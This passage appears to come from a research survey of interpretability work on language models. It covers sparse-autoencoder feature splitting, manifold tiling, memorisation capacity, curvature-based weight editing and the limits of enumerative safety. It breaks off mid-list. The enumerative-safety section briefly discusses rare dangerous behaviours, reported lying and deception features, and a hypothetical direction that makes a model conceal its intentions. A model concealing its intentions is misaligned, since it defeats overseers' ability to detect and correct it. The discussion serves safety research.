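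Feature splitting doesn't have to go on forever. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares it to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The researchers tested whether splitting stops in a small network whose task limits how many meaningful features it can have, using dictionaries from half to 16 times the width of its hidden layer. The number of features levelled off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing across all the sizes they tried when it was weak.

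### Three ways to read a split

Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for a topic and a larger one has nine. The nine might be pieces of a curve or surface, branches of a tree, or combinations of independent properties. How much a researcher can compress the nine features depends on which of these structures they form.

| Reading | Example | Observation that would support it | Shortest description |
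|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of a curve or surface | Number of characters in a line | Real activations fill the gaps between features, and moving across a gap gives sensible intermediate behaviour | One formula and a few coordinates |
| Branches of a tree | Upper-case and lower-case L | Each narrow feature has one parent, and nothing lies between its siblings | The shared part once, then an entry for every branch |
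| Combinations of properties | Blue squares | A narrow feature resembles two or more broad ones, and their effects add up | One entry for each value of each property |

Researchers can't tell these cases apart just by checking whether the narrow features are ever active together. The eight arcs of the year were almost never active together, and the same is true of the branches of a tree. It can also be true of features for combinations of properties, as Leask and colleagues explain with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active on every object. A large dictionary can have nine, one for each pair, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although the data contains only two properties with three values each.

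Tests of the model's behaviour are more informative. If the features tile a curve, moving an activation from one feature's stretch to another's should take the model's output through the values in between, as it did for weekdays in Llama. If they are branches, a point halfway between two of them shouldn't mean anything in particular. For combinations, researchers could reuse the excess measure that the Google DeepMind team applied to athletes' names. "The" and physics would replace the first name and surname, and the effect on the score of some next word, such as "Lagrangian", would replace a neuron's activity. If the excess is close to zero for nearly all next words, the word and the topic contribute separately and can be listed separately. Describing 100 words in 100 kinds of text would then take 200 entries instead of 10,000, or 700 if 5% of the pairs needed their own correction.

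The 2023 Anthropic team thought at least part of the excess was real. If a model represents "the" and physics separately, it can only add a boost for words that usually follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics. A feature for the pair can improve the prediction further by favouring words that neither property favours much alone. This is a good reason for a model to have some paired features, but it doesn't show how many of the hundred "the" features are needed. The team also acknowledged that their sparsity penalty might be pushing the dictionary to learn single features for pairs that the model represents as combinations of two.

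### Evidence for combinations and for trees

Leask and colleagues found the strongest evidence that some features are combinations of more basic ones. Some features in their larger dictionaries closely resembled several features in the smaller ones, which splitting alone wouldn't produce. They then trained a second dictionary on the directions of the first. It described 49,152 GPT-2 features using 2,304 more basic ones, about four for each. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The one for rugby included sports, words beginning with R, and Ireland. A language model given the descriptions of the basic features picked the matching original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

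Storing the directions of all 49,152 features at 16 bits per number takes about 600 million bits. Storing the basic directions instead, with a list of which ones make up each feature and in what amounts, takes about 34 million. But the second dictionary captured only 55% of the variance in the original directions. Features can also share a basic direction without the model building their concepts from it. It's hard to see how "Californian cities", one of the parts of the Android feature, would help a model identify an operating system, though text about Android may well mention Silicon Valley. The experiments also cover only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries far smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

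Trees describe some cases well. In Gemma, one feature for the letter L split into a lower-case and an upper-case feature, and a probe that used both did noticeably better than either alone. But the 2023 Anthropic team found that features from a smaller dictionary both split and merged to form those in the next one, so their relationships were more complicated than a tree. This can happen when categories overlap, as with the base64 features, where a letter can belong to a string that encodes readable text. *Tree SAE* (2026) trains a dictionary to learn trees of features, while *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes one that also allows other kinds of graph.

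It is harder to tell whether the San Francisco features are finer pieces of one thing or separate things. In the largest dictionary, the features near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. Features with more closely related meanings tend to have more similar directions. This pattern could come from a tree of places within regions or from a map-like arrangement of places.

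### Count features that depend on line width

Character counting is a useful test of the three readings because researchers know the variables involved. In the appendix to their line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues show three features that are all active between about 20 and 45 characters. The first is active whatever the line width, the second is more active on long lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line.

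Two numbers, the count and the line width, are enough to determine when each of these three features should be active, though a researcher who knew only the example texts might list them as separate concepts. The third feature, for instance, responds when the width is only slightly larger than the count. The three could therefore be overlapping patches of a two-dimensional sheet, with count along one side and width along the other. Researchers could test this by averaging the activations for every pair of count and width and checking whether the averages form a smooth sheet. If each average is also close to the sum of one part that depends on the count and another that depends on the width, the context split is a combination of two curves. The same additive test failed for the mean and spread of a distribution, so it may fail here too.

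Line width is an unusually easy context to compress because its values have an order. No known number orders physics, topology and machine learning in a way that predicts what follows "the". A curve therefore wouldn't help with topics like these, and compression would have to come from properties that combine.

The count features are also evidence about whether a curve can keep splitting indefinitely. As described earlier, dictionaries of different sizes divided the count curve into very similar stretches. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line gives the features a fixed point to develop from. They conclude that the extra features in the larger dictionaries weren't tiling this curve ever more finely.

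### How many features a curve can use up

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when tiling a manifold with ever more features would be a problem. They treat a dictionary as a fixed number N of features to divide among the concepts the model represents, each of which can be a single direction or a whole manifold.

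They rank the concepts by how often they occur and assume that the frequency of the i-th falls as a power law:

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

If the dictionary gives nᵢ features to concept i, some loss L(nᵢ) remains on the inputs where the concept occurs. Training then looks for the division that makes the total as small as possible:

total loss = Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

A discrete concept is either present or absent, so one feature is enough to represent it. The best dictionary of N features has one for each of the N most common concepts. With 100 million features, it represents 100 million concepts.

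A manifold can keep absorbing features. The team trained small dictionaries on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly as dozens of features divided the circle into shorter arcs. They model this as

L(n) = n^−β

When β is small, each extra feature helps only a little, but the gains continue as many more are added. Features are divided best among concepts when one more would help equally whichever concept received it, so pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β) must be equal for all concepts. This gives nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

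If β is larger than α, the manifolds fill up quickly, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the commonest manifolds take most of the features, and the number of concepts found grows only as

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts. As the dictionary grows, the share of its features that go to new concepts shrinks towards zero.

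A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which the most common concept was a manifold and the rest were discrete. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. The dictionary stops adding concepts when the frequency of the next concept, i^−1.5, drops to the gain from one more feature on the manifold, βn^−(1+β). With β = 0.05 and nearly 100 million features on the manifold, it stops at about 2.9 million concepts.

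This greatly affects how much a dictionary can be compressed. In the simulated dictionary, about 97% of the features are small pieces of one shape, and a researcher who found the shape's formula could replace them all with it. In a dictionary where β is larger than α, there are many features mostly because there are many concepts.

Michaud and colleagues don't say which case applies to real models, because they know neither exponent. One way to estimate α is to sort a dictionary's features by how often they are active. For two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, the curve of frequency against rank had slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This estimate is weak, because by their own formula the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative. Absorption, combined features and tiling would also distort the frequencies.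 A more speculative estimate, based on how fast language models improve as they get larger, gives 0.07 or 0.34, depending on the study.

The value of β depends on the shape. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the centre, and the higher-dimensional spheres still had room for more than 10,000 features. When the points could also vary in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept varies in strength, the dictionaries stopped tiling after about two features per dimension. They call this probably the strongest argument against the bad case, since points on the circles in real models do vary in distance from the centre. They are unsure what happens with a rippled curve that winds through many dimensions, like the one for character count.

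They also looked for direct signs of overcrowding in Gemma Scope. If thousands of features tiled one small shape, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. In some of the dictionaries, only 10 to 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined closely, one feature in each such pair was never active, and many of the active ones responded to single digits or letters. They wonder whether the dictionary had begun to tile a shape and then lost some of the features in training.

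The evidence so far therefore favours moderate tiling. The count curve takes about ten features at each dictionary size. Bhalla and colleagues often found ten features per dimension in Llama, which is more than the toy experiments predict but far fewer than the millions in the simulation. But the model assumes that each feature serves a single concept and that concepts occupy perpendicular directions. Absorption violates the first assumption and superposition violates the second, so neither exponent alone would settle the question.

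### Why some layers are harder to split

A result from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning tested the effect of curved shapes across whole models. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, used 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Earlier work at OpenAI, on a single layer of GPT-4, had found that a dictionary's error follows

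error = A·n^−a + B

where n is the number of features, A, a and B depend on how many features may be active at once, and B is a floor that no larger dictionary gets below. With about 50 active features, a was 0.181 in GPT-4, so making a dictionary ten times larger removed about a third of the error above the floor.

Zaher and colleagues found that the exponent varies greatly from layer to layer. They described the shape of each layer's activations with four numbers, including the intrinsic dimension and the curvature, which is how quickly the cloud of activations bends away from a flat surface. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. Layers with more curvature gained less from larger dictionaries. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together predicted the exponent in blocks of neighbouring layers left out of the fit, with an R² of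 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other. Formulas based only on a layer's depth did worse. The conference abstract of *The Geometric Wall* reports that coefficients fitted on one of the two models predicted the exponents in the other.

In real models, curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together, so the team used 150 artificial shapes to separate their effects. Among shapes of seven or more dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained most of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew (R² of 0.82, against 0.09 for curvature). Curvature explained more of the variation in the error that remained at the largest dictionary size (0.51, against 0.23). Dictionaries reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly, which fits the geometry, because a sum of a few directions lies in a flat space and a curved shape bends out of it.

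The word "wall" overstates the evidence in language models. The team could estimate a floor at only six of the 68 layers, and they say that showing the floor persists at unlimited size would take more dictionaries. The public dictionaries also had different amounts of training at different sizes, which could affect the exponents.

The result also doesn't show that most context-dependent features are pieces of simple curves. The curvature is a property of all the activations at a layer, with every word and topic mixed together. It could come from thousands of small curves, each with its own formula, or from one complicated shape with no short description. The study does suggest that training larger dictionaries is a poor way to find out which, especially in the most curved layers, where each added feature helps least.

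## Estimating the share of a model that few parameters could describe

Nobody has measured how much of a language model a few short formulas could replace. Adding up the known cases wouldn't give an answer, because researchers chose them one at a time and don't know how many more variables of each kind a model tracks. The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers have sorted a model's predictions into skills, measured how many bits its weights can hold, removed the weight directions that matter most for recitation, and checked how much worse a model predicts text when a dictionary replaces its activations. These methods measure different things, so the same curve can be a noticeable share of a model by one measure and a negligible share by another.

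### Sorting predictions into skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) searched for a model's basic skills and found line breaking, two years before Gurnee and colleagues explained how it works. The paper proposed that a model's abilities consist of separate units called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. A quantum might retrieve one fact or carry out one algorithm. Under this proposal, larger models have more quanta, and models learn the most frequently useful ones first.

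To look for quanta, the team used the smallest Pythia model, which has about 70 million parameters, 19 million of them outside its embedding tables. They collected 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a probability above 90%, leaving out those it could have copied from an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. For each token they computed the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction. If the model uses the same weights for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The team then clustered the tokens into 400 groups with similar gradients.

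One group consisted of newlines in text with a fixed line width, and another of numbers that continue a numerical sequence. In most groups the model predicted the same token every time, usually for a recognisable reason. The team repeated the exercise on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Its groups included the word "time" after "Once upon a", the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day", and the start of a quotation. A more abstract group involved choosing a noun that the story had already mentioned, such as the sunflower that a girl had asked to touch.

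Line breaking was one group in 400, but this doesn't make it 1/400 of the model's behaviour. Michaud and colleagues chose the number 400 and also tried others. Their sample contained only tokens the model found easy, which are the most common kind but contribute little to a model's average loss. Most of that loss comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits each. They also assumed that each prediction depends on one skill, which they call "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction.

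*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* first displays two groups, number sequences and line breaks. Both involve an ordered quantity, so a curve could describe these skills, but they are not typical of the 400 groups. A group such as "time" after "Once upon a" is a single entry in a list, however often the model uses it.

### The long tail of rare skills

The number of rare skills matters more for the share than the exact number of groups. Michaud and colleagues assume that the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to

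k^−(1+α)

This is the same kind of power law as in the previous section's dictionary capacity model, applied to skills instead of features. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the reducible part of the loss falls as N^−α, where N is the model's size. The team measured an α of 0.083 across six Pythia models, so halving the reducible loss would take a model about 4,200 times as large. The cluster sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24, which gives a second estimate of 0.24 for α.

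The two estimates sound close, but they have very different consequences for how much a short list of skills would cover.

| Estimate of α | Uses covered by the 400 commonest skills | Skills needed to cover 90% of uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.083, from loss and model size | 42% | about 600 billion |
| 0.24, from cluster sizes | 79% | about 8,000 |

If the second estimate is right, a patient team could describe most of what a model does one skill at a time. If the first is right, describing 400 skills would cover less than half of the uses, and each further description would add very little. Some rare skills could still share a rule, but each of the others would need its own description. The researchers put the uncertainty of the cluster estimate at 0.2 or more, which is enough to include both values. When they tested the method on artificial data with a known exponent of 1.4, it returned about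 1.1.

In a talk about *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud said it was complicated whether the account describes language modelling, and that not all the clusters were meaningful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, that the results often don't match interpretable skills, and that the theory leaves out how skills build on one another. Researchers still use the idea, for instance in the scaling law of *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), and have tried other ways to find the units. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) groups tokens by how the loss on them changes during training. The plain loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, finishing nouns that span several tokens. Splitting each curve into components revealed more skills, including some that the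 model acquired while its loss on the token fell smoothly.

*Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* uses percolation theory, the physics of how random connections form clusters, to predict that natural datasets consist either of one dominant low-dimensional manifold or of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. A few coordinates would describe most of the data in the first case, while a model would need something like a list in the second. The paper tests this theory on toy datasets, so its results don't show which case fits text.

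### How many bits the weights can hold

Another approach is to measure how long a list a model could store. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues did this by training small models on random strings, which contain no regularities to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits.

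A model that has memorised a string gives it a high probability, and the standard technique of arithmetic coding can compress a string of probability p to about −log₂ p bits. If the model's predictions shorten a 704-bit string to 100 bits, the other 604 bits must come from the weights. Researchers trained the same model on larger and larger sets of strings, adding up these savings over each set, until the total stopped growing. They took this plateau as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of 35,700 strings.

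Capacity grew almost in proportion to model size, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *MLPs are Hebbians* gives a short proof that no network can store more arbitrary bits than its weights contain. The 16-bit models reached about a fifth of that limit.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the curve for the number of characters in a line lies mostly in three directions of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Writing down those directions and the positions of 150 points takes about 12,700 numbers, or 204,000 bits at 16 bits each. The model could hold about 140,000 such curves. Describing line breaking fully also takes a curve for the line width and a few offsets, which roughly doubles the number of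 bits. If a model had a thousand variables of this kind, with two curves each, describing them would take up 1.4% of the capacity.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 8 billion is a 400-fold extrapolation. The figure also depends on the test. Morris and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter using invented biographies, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) therefore uses a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which ran a similar test with random labels, found only 0.78 to 0.83. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could store a little over 6 billion bits, and the thousand variables would take up about 6% of them. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that some earlier studies, including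 the one by Morris and colleagues, underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tried too few training settings.

A model's capacity is also different from what it stores. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to replace passages with general patterns. Real training sets are far too large to memorise. The team's example, an 8-billion-parameter model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it had room for about one bit per 520 tokens.

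A model that has memorised almost no passages could still consist largely of a list of facts rather than short rules. Morris and colleagues define generalisation as anything the model has learned about the process that produced the text, and memorisation as what it has learned about one particular dataset. By this definition, knowing that Paris is the capital of France is mostly generalisation, because the fact appears in a great many documents, but a description of the model would still list it as a separate fact.

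*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the space for random facts, such as the details of individual biographies, is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, because structured knowledge crowds them out and training methods discourage pure memorisation. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model that used just 1% of its estimated capacity for such facts could store 288 million bits, enough for 18 million facts at 15.6 bits each, or 1,400 count curves. There are also plenty of facts to fill that space. Lu and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

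### Removing the narrowly used weights

A more direct way to find out what a model stores as a list would be to delete the list and see what still works. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public.

The method relies on the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights change in a particular direction. (This is unrelated to the curvature of activations in the previous section.) The loss on a single memorised passage is sharply curved, because a small change to the right weights stops the model from reciting it. But each passage depends on its own directions, so the loss averaged over a lot of text is nearly flat in those directions, while it stays curved in directions that many inputs share.

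The team estimated the average curvature separately for each weight matrix. Over about 20 million tokens, they recorded the vectors a that entered the matrix and the gradients g at its output, then averaged the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ into two matrices, A and G. Each pairing of a principal direction v of A, with strength μ, and a principal direction u of G, with strength λ, defines one component of the weights, which takes input along v and produces output along u. The curvature along this component is approximately λ × μ, so it is high when typical inputs activate v strongly and the output along u matters for the predictions.

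The researchers then ranked the components, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in the MLPs of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model.

Before the edit, the model could complete almost every passage in a test set of memorised training text. Afterwards it completed 3.4% of them exactly. On a separate set of historical quotations, which the team had not used to tune the edit, the share fell to 16.1%. After an existing method that learns from examples of what to forget, the model could still complete 60% of the quotations. The edited model still wrote coherent text, although its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The edit harmed its other abilities to very different degrees.

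| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edited model's scores fell most on rare facts. In the dataset of relations by Hernandez and colleagues, it did about as well as before on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers, but its score for companies' chief executives fell by 78%. That was also the relation that no linear formula could read out of GPT-J.

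The results for mathematics are harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. It scored as well as before on university-level computer science questions, so it hadn't become worse at technical subjects in general. The errors would suggest that the model had memorised its sums if low-curvature weights held only lists. But Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they removed could contain precise and sophisticated structure, such as the helix that other models use to represent numbers and seem to use for addition.

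So the edit separates weights that many inputs use from weights that few inputs use, which is not the same as separating rules from lists. Arithmetic may be a rule that few inputs need, and line breaking could be another, since only fixed-width text needs it. Conversely, the largest cities of countries are list entries that survived the edit, presumably because they come up often. The experiment gives good evidence that reciting, recalling rare facts and calculating depend on more specialised weights than logic does, but it doesn't measure how short a description of either group of weights would be.

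A much smaller study, *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025), offers similar evidence. It looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-7B that are most active in recall and in reasoning. Disabling the recall parts reduced accuracy by 15% on factual questions and 2% on linguistic puzzles, and disabling the reasoning parts had roughly the opposite effect. The test had only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five answers.

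### What dictionaries leave out

Dictionaries give a different kind of limit. Any short description that someone builds from a dictionary's features will miss whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this missing part in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 features active per token, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

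0.186 + 2.708 × W^−0.317

where W is the number of features. The formula gives about 31% for a dictionary of 16,000 features and 22% for one of a million. If the trend continues, even an unlimited dictionary would leave 18.6% unexplained.

Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict part of the error. The rest, the nonlinear error, was about 12% of the total variance and stayed nearly constant at every dictionary size. New dictionaries trained on this nonlinear error fitted worse than those trained on the predictable part, and their features were harder to interpret. Larger and smaller dictionaries also did badly on largely the same tokens. This suggests that the nonlinear error isn't made up of rare features that a bigger dictionary would capture, though the team doesn't know what it is. It might come from curved shapes that a few straight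 directions fit badly, in which case part of it might have a short description of another kind.

Explained variance is a poor guide to what matters for a model's predictions, as Quemy's work on GPT-2 showed, so researchers also insert the reconstruction into the model and measure the loss on the next token. They often report the result as "loss recovered":

1 − (loss with the dictionary − original loss) / (loss with the activations erased − original loss)

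Loss recovered makes dictionaries look better than they are. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, replacing a layer's output with a dictionary's reconstruction raises it to 2.5, and erasing that output raises it to 12. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.5/10 = 95%. The score is this high because erasing a whole layer's output does so much damage that almost any replacement does well by comparison.

Critics of the measure prefer to estimate the size of an intact model with the same loss. With the Pythia exponent of 0.083, and assuming the loss could in principle fall to zero, a model with a loss of 2.5 is about a fifteenth the size of one with a loss of 2.0. If some of the loss is irreducible, the equivalent model is even smaller. By the same conversion, the edited OLMo model, with a perplexity of 22.8, performs about as well as an intact model half its size, although the edit changed only three layers.

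The best-known figure of this kind is the one for GPT-4 from the first section, a tenth of the training computing power. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it as an example of how much dictionaries lose. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data together, so a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power would have about a third of its size and a third of its training data. According to the theory of quanta, that model would have about a third of GPT-4's skills, missing the rarest two-thirds.

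The comparison is only rough, because a dictionary may damage common skills slightly instead of deleting rare ones, and because the conversion needs reliable loss figures for smaller models of the same type, which few outside the large companies have. The GPT-4 figure also covers a single layer, and tracing a computation requires replacing several layers at once, which may add to the damage. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reduces the damage by making small changes to the language model so that it works better with the dictionary, but the explanation then describes a slightly different model.

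A good score wouldn't prove that a description is short either. A dictionary made of all the model's own neurons would reconstruct the model perfectly and compress nothing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced the GPT-4 dictionary, raises a similar problem when it compares dictionaries of different sizes. More features make it easier to reach a low error, so you can't tell from the error alone which dictionary is better.

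### A range for each measure

Each of the four measures gives a rough range, but only the first two estimate how much short rules could cover. The other two measure larger categories, namely weights that many inputs share and activations that a dictionary can reconstruct. Either category could also contain long lists.

| Measure | Range | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | From 0.5% to just under half of easily predicted tokens | Clusters are real skills of similar size. The low end counts only number sequences and line breaks, and the high end adds every cluster whose answers vary |
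| Storage | 1–6% of memorisation capacity | A model has a thousand variables with two curves each, and stores 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter |
| Weights | 93–106% of performance kept on logic and supplied texts, 66–86% on mathematics and remembered facts | Rules use widely shared weight directions, which arithmetic may contradict |
| Reconstruction | 69–78% of variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, or a tenth of GPT-4's training compute | Short descriptions have to be built from dictionary features |

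The number of variables in the storage row is a guess, and the share changes in proportion to it. With ten thousand variables, the curves would take up 14% of the larger capacity and more than half of the smaller one. The unsupervised searches provide little evidence for that many variables, but they have covered only a few layers and models.

### Few bits, many uses

A small share of a model's bits can account for a much larger share of what it does, mainly because models use some skills far more often than others. Suppose a model has learned a million skills that take up equal space. The 400 it uses most often fill 0.04% of that space but, with the two values of α above, would account for 60% to 82% of all skill uses. This applies equally to frequent list entries and rules, so it is a reason to describe common skills first, whichever kind they are.

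Rules also have the advantage of applying to cases nobody has listed. The helix formula covers 10,000 different sums, while an entry in a table of athletes answers questions about one athlete. Measured in bits, the table and the rule can be about equally important, but the rule lets a model answer many more different questions.

The importance of this loss also depends on what people use a model for. Many tasks, such as summarising a document or checking an argument, supply the necessary facts. The edited OLMo model answered 64.8% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, from memory, compared with 78.0% before the edit. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article, the edited model scored 72.0% and the original 76.0%. Someone who mainly uses a model for tasks that supply the facts could consider its poorer recall a minor loss.

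However, logical reasoning doesn't necessarily have a short description just because it survived the edit. Merullo and colleagues showed that it depends on weights that many inputs share, but nobody has found a formula for it like the one for character counts. The easy tokens in the clustering study also poorly represent the behaviour people care about, because people judge a model partly by its answers to rare and difficult questions. Questions about who runs a particular company are so uncommon that getting most of them wrong would hardly change the model's average loss, but a person who asks one needs the model to have stored that fact.

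## What complete reverse engineering could mean if part of the model stays a list

A behaviour that a model shows once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to its average loss, but if the behaviour is dangerous, it may be the one the model's developers most need to know about. This is largely why some researchers want to explain a whole model, including its rare skills. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

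### Listing everything and checking it

The safety argument based on this goal is called enumerative safety. Researchers would break a model's computation into parts they understand, confirm that the list of parts is complete, and check whether each part is dangerous. If none is, they would conclude that the model won't do anything dangerous, even on inputs nobody has tried. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces the strategy to *Toy Models of Superposition* and the essay *Interpretability Dreams*, and doubts that the strategy is a good one unless features account for nearly everything in a model.

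A long list doesn't by itself defeat the argument. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million features in use. At one minute each, reading them all would take 200,000 hours, or a year of work for a hundred people, and AI agents could do it more cheaply.

It is harder to make sure that nothing is missing. The concepts that dictionaries miss are mostly rare, and a hidden dangerous behaviour would probably be rare too.

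Researchers could avoid this problem by listing the model's neurons, which are finite in number and cover everything the MLP layers do. But if part of the model is a lookup table, a neuron there may respond to an arbitrary mixture of athletes, and a reviewer can't call such a neuron safe or dangerous. Writing out the table fact by fact makes each entry readable, but the reviewer still learns nothing about inputs that aren't on the list. A rule does cover such inputs. For example, a boundary head's offset describes how the head responds at line widths that nobody tested, although the failure with "@@" shows that even a good rule has unexpected exceptions. So the parts of a model without rules mainly threaten the last step of the argument, the inference from a checked list to untried inputs.

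That inference has a second weakness, which would remain even if every part of the model followed a rule. Harmless parts can combine into something harmful. A model that understands chemistry, can plan and writes persuasively could misuse all three without a separate feature for doing so. A worrying feature may also be innocent. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reported features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

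If researchers find a direction that makes a model conceal its intentions, and changing it changes the behaviour, they have learned something important however little of the rest they understand. But without understanding the whole model, they can rule out a behaviour only by checking every relevant case. A developer can confirm that a model gives the right sport for 1,500 athletes by asking about each one, but can't ask it every question that might lead to harm.

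### Catalogues of neurons

One response to long lists is to accept them and make them readable. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are already understandable and that the field gave up on them too early. He bases part of his case on InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network he helped study. Researchers had found a neuron in it that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and took this as evidence that networks combine unrelated concepts in a single neuron. According to a newsroomamerica.com article (2026) that summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share.

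He also re-examined the circuit originally used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He found no later neuron that reads the combination and knows of no other published circuit like it. When he retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that each had several unrelated meanings.

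For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models explain much of the difference, but Cammarata says the figure also depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

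He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns related to its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains why these three patterns, and not random ones, share a neuron, but it doesn't make the description much shorter. Nobody could get from "iy" to "do it yourself" without knowing what "diy" stands for, so each new pattern still needs its own entry.

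In November 2026, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features.

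Tigges and colleagues then grouped the occasions on which a neuron fired by the neurons that drove it and the neurons that used its output, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, and the rest had only a few. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Grouping by use as well as by input improves on reading example texts, because passages that look unrelated may lead the model to make the same prediction.

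AI agents wrote the descriptions by running their own experiments on each neuron. The team tested these in three ways.

- A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
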